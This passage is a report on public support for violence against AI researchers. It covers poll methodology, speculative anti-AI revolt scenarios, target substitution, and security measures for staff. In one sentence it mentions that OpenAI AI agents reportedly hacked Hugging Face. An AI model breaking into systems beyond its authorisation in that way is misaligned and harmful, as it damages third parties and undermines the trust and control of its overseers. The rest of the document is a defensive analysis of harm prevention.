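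The *Fall 2025 Harvard Youth Poll* also suggests that many young people accept violence only in special circumstances. In the poll, 28% accepted it when the government violates individual rights, but only 12% when an election is fraudulent. Emotional and economic strain explained these attitudes far better than political identity did. That should worry AI companies more than a partisan divide would, because young people are also the most likely to find that AI has taken over the jobs they trained for.

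No pollster appears to have asked a comparable question about the attack on Altman's home. A poll of 1,012 likely voters a week after the attack, for Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), included questions on AI but none on the attack. It found that 40% expected AI to be more helpful than harmful to humanity and 37% expected the reverse. Fortune (2026) described a generational divide in how people reacted online, and The Soufan Center found far fewer messages supporting Altman's attacker than Thompson's killer. Online posts are a poor substitute for a poll because most people never write them.

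Approval might be lower in Altman's case, because millions of Americans have had an insurer refuse to pay for their treatment, while far fewer can yet point to a way AI has harmed them personally. Ordinary researchers might attract even less anger, because few people know who they are. That could change if AI causes mass layoffs and people blame those who built it.

### How polls exaggerate support for violence

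Some respondents who appear to support violence have misunderstood the question. In May 2025 a University of Chicago research centre reported that about 40% of Democrats supported using force to remove President Trump from office. For *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, Kennedy asked 520 Americans two questions based on the centre's survey in September 2025, and an AI interviewer asked them what they meant by their answers.

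Many respondents did not mean violence. People often understood "use of force" to include legal action or the non-violent involvement of the military, according to Ohio State University. Once Kennedy removed this confusion, only about 8% of Democrats supported political violence, according to Ground News' *Here's the One Big Thing the Polls Get Wrong*. The results are preliminary, and Kennedy ran the survey two days after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when people may have been more reluctant than usual to admit approving of violence.

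A survey about AI could go wrong in the same way. Someone who agrees that "force may be necessary to stop AI" could be thinking of a court order, a police raid or an international treaty. Careful screening of respondents does not solve this problem. The Skeptic Research Center's *Support for Political Violence Among Americans* strictly checked that its 3,000 respondents were paying attention, but one of its statements was "Violence is often necessary to create social change". A peaceful person thinking of the American Revolution could agree with that.

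Careless answers are a separate problem, and they distort estimates of rare opinions most. Suppose 2% of the public thinks it is acceptable to attack an AI researcher, and pollsters ask 1,000 people whether they agree. Fifty of them answer yes or no at random without reading the question, so about 25 say yes. Of the 950 who do read it, 19 say yes. The poll then shows about 4.4% approval, more than twice the true figure.

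Of the 44 apparent supporters, 25 never read the question. A journalist's profile of people who support attacks on researchers would therefore mostly describe people who click through surveys without reading them. If 40% of the public had really approved, the same 50 careless respondents would have raised the result only to 40.5%.

More in Common's *From Our Archives* reports that careless answers alone can inflate estimates of support for political violence by more than 40%, enough to turn 5% into 7%. The problem seems worst among young adults in online surveys that anyone can join. When the Pew Research Center asked people in one such survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Careless answers are unlikely to explain most of Emerson's 41%, but they could explain much of a result below 10%.

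### Support fell while the attacks continued

Approval of political violence in the United States has not risen in recent years. Researchers at UC Davis have run a nationally representative survey every year since 2022. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports that support fell in 2023 and changed little in 2024. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that it was also fairly stable in 2025. The researchers found a "broad decrease" between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

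All four American incidents with a plausible link to AI took place in that last year, as did the increase in threats that Liferaft reported. The number of attacks can grow while the public becomes less tolerant of violence, because a handful of attackers is too few to visibly affect a national survey.

The decrease was uneven. *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining* (Knighton, 2026) cites results for three statements about a potential need for violence. In 2026 no more than 9% of Americans strongly agreed with any of them, but the only statement to lose a statistically significant amount of support since 2025 was that Americans may have to use force to save a disappearing way of life. Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement agreed with all three more strongly than before. More Americans also expected a civil war, though the share who thought the country needed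 one hardly changed.

*Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that willingness to hurt people fell across the political spectrum. This is more reassuring for AI researchers than a change in abstract attitudes to violence would be. However, the survey follows many of the same people from year to year, and those who keep answering may be calmer than those who drop out.

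National polls can also miss changes among activists. Research published by Brookings found that support for violence among participants in anti-Trump demonstrations had grown during Trump's second term, at least until a protest in October 2025. The protests were overwhelmingly peaceful. Repeated surveys at demonstrations outside AI companies would give a better early warning than another national poll about AI.

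An attack can reduce support for violence. According to a study described by PsyPost, Republicans became less supportive of partisan violence after someone tried to assassinate Trump in 2024, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The attack seems to have affected mainly people who identified with the victim. Few Americans identify with an AI company, so the attack on Altman's home may have had little effect on support for violence among the people most hostile to him.

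### Approval, willingness and action

The share of people who seem to support violence depends heavily on whether a survey asks about a principle, a particular act or their own intentions. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* analysed a 2022 UC Davis survey of 8,620 adults that asked about all three. Many respondents thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. That group includes people who accepted it for only one aim, so a longer list of aims tends to produce a larger total.

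| What people answered | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence is usually or always justified for at least one of 17 aims | US adults, 2022 | 25–27% of Democrats, 35–50% of Republicans, depending on strength of affiliation | Pear |
| Violence is acceptable in at least one circumstance | Young Americans, 2025 | 39% | Claremont McKenna College |
| Damaging property as a protest is justified | US adults, 2025 | 7% | PRRI |
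| Assault is acceptable for a cause they share | US adults, 2026 | About 7% | Verasight |
| Very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes | US adults, 2022 | Under 3% | Pear |

People also say they are willing to use violence much more often than they use it. If 2% of the roughly 270 million American adults said they were willing to threaten or hurt someone for political purposes, that would be more than five million people, and nearly all of them do neither. Some probably answered the survey carelessly. Others may imagine a situation that never arises, or may overestimate their own courage.

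People who approve of violence may differ from those who commit it. Fox News reported that in a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, women were more supportive than men of violence against Trump and another prominent figure. Yet the suspects in the attempts on Trump's life and in the killings of Thompson and Kirk were all male. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, which reanalysed studies from 1995 to 2025, also found that the characteristics that predict support differ from those that predict violent behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from opinion polls what kind of person might attack a researcher.

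Polls are probably a better guide to harassment than to violence. Posting an insult or a home address takes a minute and carries little risk, so a larger share of those who approve may do it. PRRI found that only 5% of Americans thought it justified to publish an opponent's address or phone number so that people would harass the family. But in research by Zilinsky, nearly 20% supported sharing the location of a political figure they were hostile to. The questions differ, and Zilinsky's did not mention a family, but the contrast fits a pattern Good Authority describes, in which people who oppose violence in principle sometimes accept it against someone they fear. A campaign that persuaded people to fear a particular AI researcher might gain far more support for harassing her than a general survey would suggest.

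### What a potential attacker might take from public approval

A potential attacker responds to what he believes other people think, and that belief can be badly wrong. Americans overestimate support for political murder in the other party by a factor of at least 15, according to The Fulcrum. Someone who spends hours in a forum where people joke about killing AI executives might overestimate public support by even more. Inaccurate polls could worsen the overestimate if newspapers report them prominently.

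Praise for one attack may have influenced the man accused of another. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly talked about "Luigi'ing" technology executives about a year after Thompson's death, when he could have seen thousands of people praising Luigi Mangione. He may have wanted similar admiration, or he may equally have borrowed a popular word for an idea he already had. Nobody can tell from a single case how much the praise mattered.

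Approval could also help an attacker by keeping other people quiet. The Luddites' neighbours refused to inform on them even for large rewards. Most lone attackers tell a friend or relative what they intend to do. If that person thinks AI companies deserve violence, they might not tell the police about a plan to hurt a researcher, even if they would never commit violence themselves.

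## How a movement could reach researchers and what would protect them

Writers imagined attacks on the builders of intelligent machines long before frontier AI existed. Their scenarios are guesswork, but some are specific enough to compare with real events.

### Scenarios of a revolt against AI

The bleakest forecast comes from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he predicted that brain-like computers would lead to the main political issue of the 21st century. "Artilect" is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. His 2005 book *The Artilect War*, which he later condensed into a paper, describes how the dispute would escalate.

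Robots become more intelligent every year until people start to panic, and political parties form around the question of whether to keep making them smarter. Then opponents begin killing the chief executives of companies that build artificial brains, and arsonists attack robot factories. Finally the opponents, whom he calls Terrans, seize power worldwide and try to exterminate the builders, or Cosmists, who have been arming themselves. The Terrans reason that killing a few million builders is better than letting machines kill everyone, and that they must strike before the machines are too powerful to fight. Billions die in the war that follows.

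De Garis has little evidence for this. He gets the death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He infers a bitter division from votes at his own talks, where audiences split between 40–60 and 60–40 on whether humanity should build such machines. People who attend a lecture on artilects are hardly typical of the public, and voting against the machines doesn't show that someone would kill to stop them.

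Parts of de Garis's story have come true on a tiny scale. AI is a campaign issue, a man allegedly firebombed a chief executive's home, and saboteurs have attacked buildings and power supplies. But the killers in the story belong to a worldwide political camp, whereas HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* suggests it may be too early to call violence against AI an organised movement. De Garis also misjudged the people building AI. His Cosmists would never call for slower development, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both did in September 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Even in his story, killing executives only strengthens the Cosmists' resolve.

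*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes much less public opposition. In it, by late 2026 the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, many people fear for their own jobs, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The real protests in early 2026 were far smaller. According to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, organisers claimed up to 500 people at a march on the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital over data centres. Crowds may have grown since then, but opponents of AI had their greatest success in local votes on data centres, which don't depend on large protests in Washington.

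Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley, published *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) within days of the attack on Sam Altman's home. She defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted", however useful it may be. She called that month's attacks "only warning shots" for how nasty the politics would become. She draws on the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who distinguishes technologies that help people do new things, such as the telescope, from those that replace workers, such as the power loom. People are more likely to resist the second kind.

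Sun was right that AI would become a much bigger political issue within months. Her expectation of more violence is harder to assess. She counted two attacks on Altman, though OpenAI later said the second had nothing to do with him. Of the nine incidents since 2025 with a plausible link to AI, only the envelope at Anthropic and the vandalism in Montreal came after her essay, and neither hurt anyone, though threats did increase that spring.

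### Four routes to researchers

These scenarios don't explain how hostility would spread from a company or its chief executive to the scientists who work there. It could happen in at least four ways.

| Route | Trigger | People most exposed | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Rapid layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Employers and AI executives, then highly paid researchers | Threats after layoffs; campaigns that blame technical staff for profiting |
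| Disaster | Deaths or a major breakdown that people attribute to AI | The team that built the system | Press, politicians or online crowds naming individuals before anyone knows the cause |
| Hostile government | Officials who want to punish AI companies or their critics | Staff who test models or wrote relevant messages; academics who depend on grants | Demands for years of correspondence; speeches that name researchers; sudden reviews of grants |
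| Insider | A researcher decides that her employer is ignoring a fatal danger | Colleagues and managers | Threats, or a fixation on one colleague |

### A sharp loss of jobs

Anger over lost jobs would probably reach employers before it reached the people who build AI. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* reports that the chief executive of the software company WiseTech Global received a handwritten threat of violence against his family after the company announced it was cutting nearly 2,000 jobs because of AI.

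Researchers would be in more danger if somebody persuaded people who had lost their jobs that researchers had profited at their expense. Some researchers' pay makes this easier. Meta offered a few top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and 600 OpenAI employees cashed in stock worth $6.6 billion, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026). The OpenAI employees received an average of $11 million each. Most AI researchers earn far less, especially in universities, but a stranger who reads about the payouts can't tell who received them.

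Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the AI community itself promotes the belief that anyone without a stake in frontier AI will have no economic power. She pointed out that most people cannot escape this "permanent underclass" by getting a job at OpenAI. Someone who heard that after losing an office job could easily think researchers had secured their own future and abandoned everyone else.

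Giving people a way to negotiate could interrupt this route. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for the podcast, summarises her comparison with 20th-century factory automation, when unions let workers bargain. Sun expects AI populism to escalate if people have no equivalent. She favours a "grand bargain" that would address the public's main fears and share the gains from AI, but admits she doesn't know what it would contain. The bargain would also be hardest to afford in the future she calls a nightmare, in which AI disrupts the economy without producing much growth.

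### A disaster attributed to AI

A disaster could expose researchers much faster, because people would want to know who had built the system. The first reports would name a company. People might then look for the team responsible and find its members' names on technical papers before anyone had established what went wrong.

The connection with AI would not have to be real. In 2020 a false rumour about 5G led to abuse of telecoms engineers within weeks. A real AI failure that killed people would also leave grieving relatives, who would have far more reason to be angry than people who believed that rumour.

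A small test of public reaction came when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that the hack had captured public attention by September. None of the nine incidents has a reported link to the hack. This is only slightly reassuring, because people are likely to react much more strongly to deaths than to a computer intrusion.

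Researchers who had warned of the danger might not be any safer. An angry relative could read their warnings as proof that they knew the risk and kept working.

A trusted investigation could reduce the pressure to find an individual culprit. Air accident investigators in many countries work separately from the courts and concentrate on preventing the next crash. A similar body for AI could establish what failed, while victims seek compensation from the company.

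### A hostile government

A government can legally put pressure on far more researchers than a lone attacker could reach. Lawmakers would probably start with the company, as Representative Greg Casar's promise to summon chief executives suggests. They might then demand internal messages, find a researcher who had expressed private doubts or made a tasteless joke, and call her to explain herself in public. If the company had misled officials about a model's safety, prosecutors might also investigate the staff who tested the model.

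Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government that cut research grants to punish the AI industry would mainly hurt university scientists, many of whom have never worked on a frontier model. Researchers could also face demands for their correspondence, as climate scientists and virologists already have. The pressure on AI researchers may be greater because people could blame AI products for losing their jobs.

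Officials might do this without caring much about AI. Sun found in Washington that politicians were using AI to justify policies they already wanted, such as a tax on billionaires or more government control over private companies. An official who wanted to weaken universities could use AI in the same way. Allies of the industry could also do this. An official who shared President Trump's belief in a conspiracy against AI might investigate researchers for warning about the technology rather than for building it.

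Ordinary regulation, such as a law that requires companies to test their models, can give worried people a remedy without singling out any researcher. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage told The National (2026) that technology executives too often equate regulation with giving in to anti-technology extremism.

### An insider who turns on colleagues

Veilleux-Lepage also considers a researcher who comes to believe she has helped build something catastrophic. This route is hypothetical, since he knows of no AI researcher who has committed or planned political violence for this reason. He compares such a person with Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who leaked American government secrets. Leaking makes sense to someone who thinks publicity will lead to change, but a researcher who thought there was no time for that might try to stop the work directly.

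So far, worried insiders have resigned, spoken out or organised. Fortune (2026) describes Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024, and a collective action by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. The timing gives the next worried researcher a reason to try publicity first, although it does not prove that Coxon changed their minds.

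Employers can weaken that reason by punishing people who speak up. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, colleagues with the same concerns may have concluded that there was no point in raising them. Whistleblower protections such as California's therefore also have some security value.

Guards and badges are less useful against someone who works in the building. Employers should look for the same behaviour that would worry them in an outsider, such as a threat or an obsession with one person, and should not treat dissent as a warning sign. If they treated every worried employee as a suspect, people would hide their doubts, and managers would lose the chance to answer them.

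### Whether guarding executives moves the risk

Veilleux-Lepage thinks better security for AI executives may shift some of the risk to researchers, an effect called target substitution. The idea comes from economists, who treat attackers as people with limited resources choosing among several methods. If a government makes one method harder, some attackers will give up and others will switch to another.

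The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tested this by looking at how different kinds of terrorist attack rose or fell after governments introduced new defences. After American airports installed screening devices in January 1973, hijackings declined, but hostage-taking increased in places with less protection. Enders told the University of Alabama that making hijackings more difficult encouraged terrorists to take hostages in other ways or to hijack planes elsewhere.

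Their findings on embassies are more relevant to AI researchers. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), attacks on US embassies declined after the United States fortified them, but assassinations of officials and military personnel outside protected compounds increased. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* says terrorists were attacking embassy staff outside the grounds because the embassies had become harder to attack.

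Guards can therefore reduce the total number of attacks while increasing the danger to some people. Suppose ten people would otherwise attack AI executives, but better security deters six. If four of those six give up and two attack researchers instead, the total falls from ten attacks to six, but researchers face two more.

Other research suggests that such a shift is far from certain. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, re-examined the introduction of airport metal detectors, looking at groups that had attacked aviation before. They found that some kinds of attack replaced others, but that the benefits of protection also spread, an effect criminologists call a "diffusion of benefits". It can happen when offenders overestimate the protection or give up instead of making a new plan. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*,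 tested whether stronger security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. Their results did not support that idea.

Much of this evidence concerns organised groups with long campaigns, but the people who have attacked or threatened individuals over AI seem to have acted alone. Whether they would attack a substitute target depends on what they want. Someone obsessed with Altman gains little by attacking an unknown engineer, but a person who hates everyone at OpenAI, or who thinks that killing scientists would delay a dangerous model, might consider the engineer just as good a target.

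Companies have been spending more on executives' security for several years, but none of the nine incidents was aimed at a named researcher. Nine cases are too few to rule out attackers switching from executives to less protected staff. Since a company can't know whether an attacker would switch, it should improve basic protection for its staff whenever it gives its executives more guards.

### What obscurity can and cannot do

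Most researchers are protected mainly because few people have heard of them. Outside the main technology centres, people who can name an AI company at all almost always name OpenAI, according to JBizNews' *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent*. Very few could name a scientist at any of its competitors.

The risk to each researcher is also smaller because there are many of them. If one attacker a year chose a victim at random from 10,000 researchers, each would have a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen that year. Attackers don't choose at random, so this average would overstate the danger to most researchers and greatly understate it for a few prominent ones.

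James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who advises executives on security, told Benefits and Pensions Monitor that attackers choose leaders for what their companies represent, not for anything they have done personally. An attacker who thinks this way might not care how little a researcher contributed, even though it is hard to blame one person for a model that hundreds of people built, most of them working on a small part.

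A researcher can also lose her obscurity quickly. Coxon was little known before his resignation went viral, and a politician or a popular social media account could make another researcher famous without her consent. Many researchers need some publicity to do their jobs. They publish under their own names, teach, speak at conferences and list their work on university websites. Universities keep many buildings open to students and visitors, so an academic who has never worked for an AI company may have less protection than the staff of one.

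Someone can threaten a company's employees without knowing any of their names. In April 2026, according to Ellis and colleagues, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened online to skin employees' children. Every parent at the company had reason to feel threatened, however obscure their work was.

### What companies spend, and on whom

The share of S&P 500 companies providing some form of security for their top executives rose from 23.5% in 2021 to 39.7% in 2025, and the median value of that security rose from roughly $44,000 to $136,000, according to Equilar figures in Benefits and Pensions Monitor. Nvidia's security costs rose from $690,000 in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2025. Meta spent $22 million in 2025 on protecting Mark Zuckerberg and his family, more than Google, Apple, Amazon and Netflix together spent on security for their executives. SpaceX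 paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice as much as two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*.

AI is only part of the reason for these increases. Equilar's research director told Benefits and Pensions Monitor that spending rose much faster after the killing of Brian Thompson, and that companies also copy their competitors. Zuckerberg was famous and controversial long before frontier AI.

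American companies must disclose security benefits for their top executives, but not what they spend on protecting ordinary staff, so outsiders can't tell how much protection researchers receive. It is probably less than executives receive. Spending $136,000 a year on each of 1,000 researchers would cost a company $136 million annually. It could protect them more cheaply by dealing with threats early and making details of their private lives harder to find.

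### Protection that could reach ordinary researchers

A good system for reporting threats gives everyone who works at an organisation one place to send a worrying message. That includes receptionists and contractors, who may see it first. Somebody with training then judges how serious the message is, warns the person it targets and calls the police if necessary. AI companies and universities could also tell one another about the threats they receive, since each might otherwise see only a single odd email from someone who is threatening several of them.

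Such a system should record threats, stalking and attempts to get into buildings, and ignore lawful criticism. Otherwise it could turn into the broader monitoring of activists that Krištopaitytė (2026) describes in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. A company could reduce that risk by setting a date for deleting each record and letting someone outside the security team review the records.

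Home addresses are harder to control. Hamilton advises executives to conceal theirs as far as possible, but says they must assume that someone will eventually find out where they live. Companies can pay for services that ask data brokers to remove addresses and repeat the request when, as often happens, the addresses reappear. Families need advice too. The president of the security firm Crisis24 said that his own staff had worked out his daughter's movements from public information.

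The law already helps some people hide their addresses. A 2022 federal law lets American judges ask websites to remove personal information. California gives a substitute address to victims of stalking and to people who work in reproductive health care. Legislators could extend these protections to researchers who have received credible threats. A blanket exemption for the AI industry would be harder to justify, because journalists and residents use property records to uncover fraud and conflicts of interest. It would also look like another privilege for rich companies, which many people think have too many privileges already.

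Conference organisers can ask people to register, agree on a plan with the venue and police, and train staff to handle disruptions calmly. They should still allow hostile questions and peaceful protests outside. A large company can afford this easily, but a student society or a small academic workshop may cancel its event if it has to pay for guards. Organisers of larger conferences could set aside money for smaller ones.

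Junior researchers usually have the least help. A doctoral student whose name appears on a controversial paper may have no security department, no lawyer and no savings to pay for a temporary move. Her university can give her a contact who answers outside office hours, arrange for someone else to read abusive messages, and pay for a hotel or better locks. It can also let her turn down interviews without harming her career. This support costs far less than a bodyguard, and Peetz and her colleagues found that scientists were much less likely to leave their jobs after intimidation when they saw senior managers as supportive.

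Researchers who face subpoenas need independent legal advice, because an employer's lawyers may put the company's interests first. Employers should agree in advance to pay for this advice. Professional associations could do the same for academics and for staff who have fallen out with their employers.

### What protection could cost research and debate

Companies and universities could reduce the danger further by removing names from papers, closing buildings to the public and holding events in private, but each of these measures would also make research worse. Scientists need their names on papers to get jobs and credit, and readers need those names to judge whether a paper's authors have a financial interest in the result. A student who can't attend a lecture may never meet the researchers who would have encouraged her to join the field.

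The public would also lose its best sources of information about frontier AI. Researchers who warn about their employers' work need to speak under their own names to be believed. A security rule that limits public appearances also keeps critical employees away from journalists, which companies may welcome. Staff willing to accept the risk of speaking should be free to do so and still receive protection.

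Secrecy could even increase hostility. Mauro Lubrano told The National that people who suffer from technological progress have a right to help shape it, and that listening to their concerns could reduce extremism. If its scientists never appeared in public, the industry would find it much harder to listen to those concerns and would look more like the secretive elite its opponents describe.

Universities and companies can keep researchers' names on papers without helping strangers find their homes. They can publish a shared office address instead of a personal phone number, keep staff schedules off public websites, and direct messages from strangers to a monitored account. Colleagues could still contact the researchers, and readers would still know who was responsible for the work.
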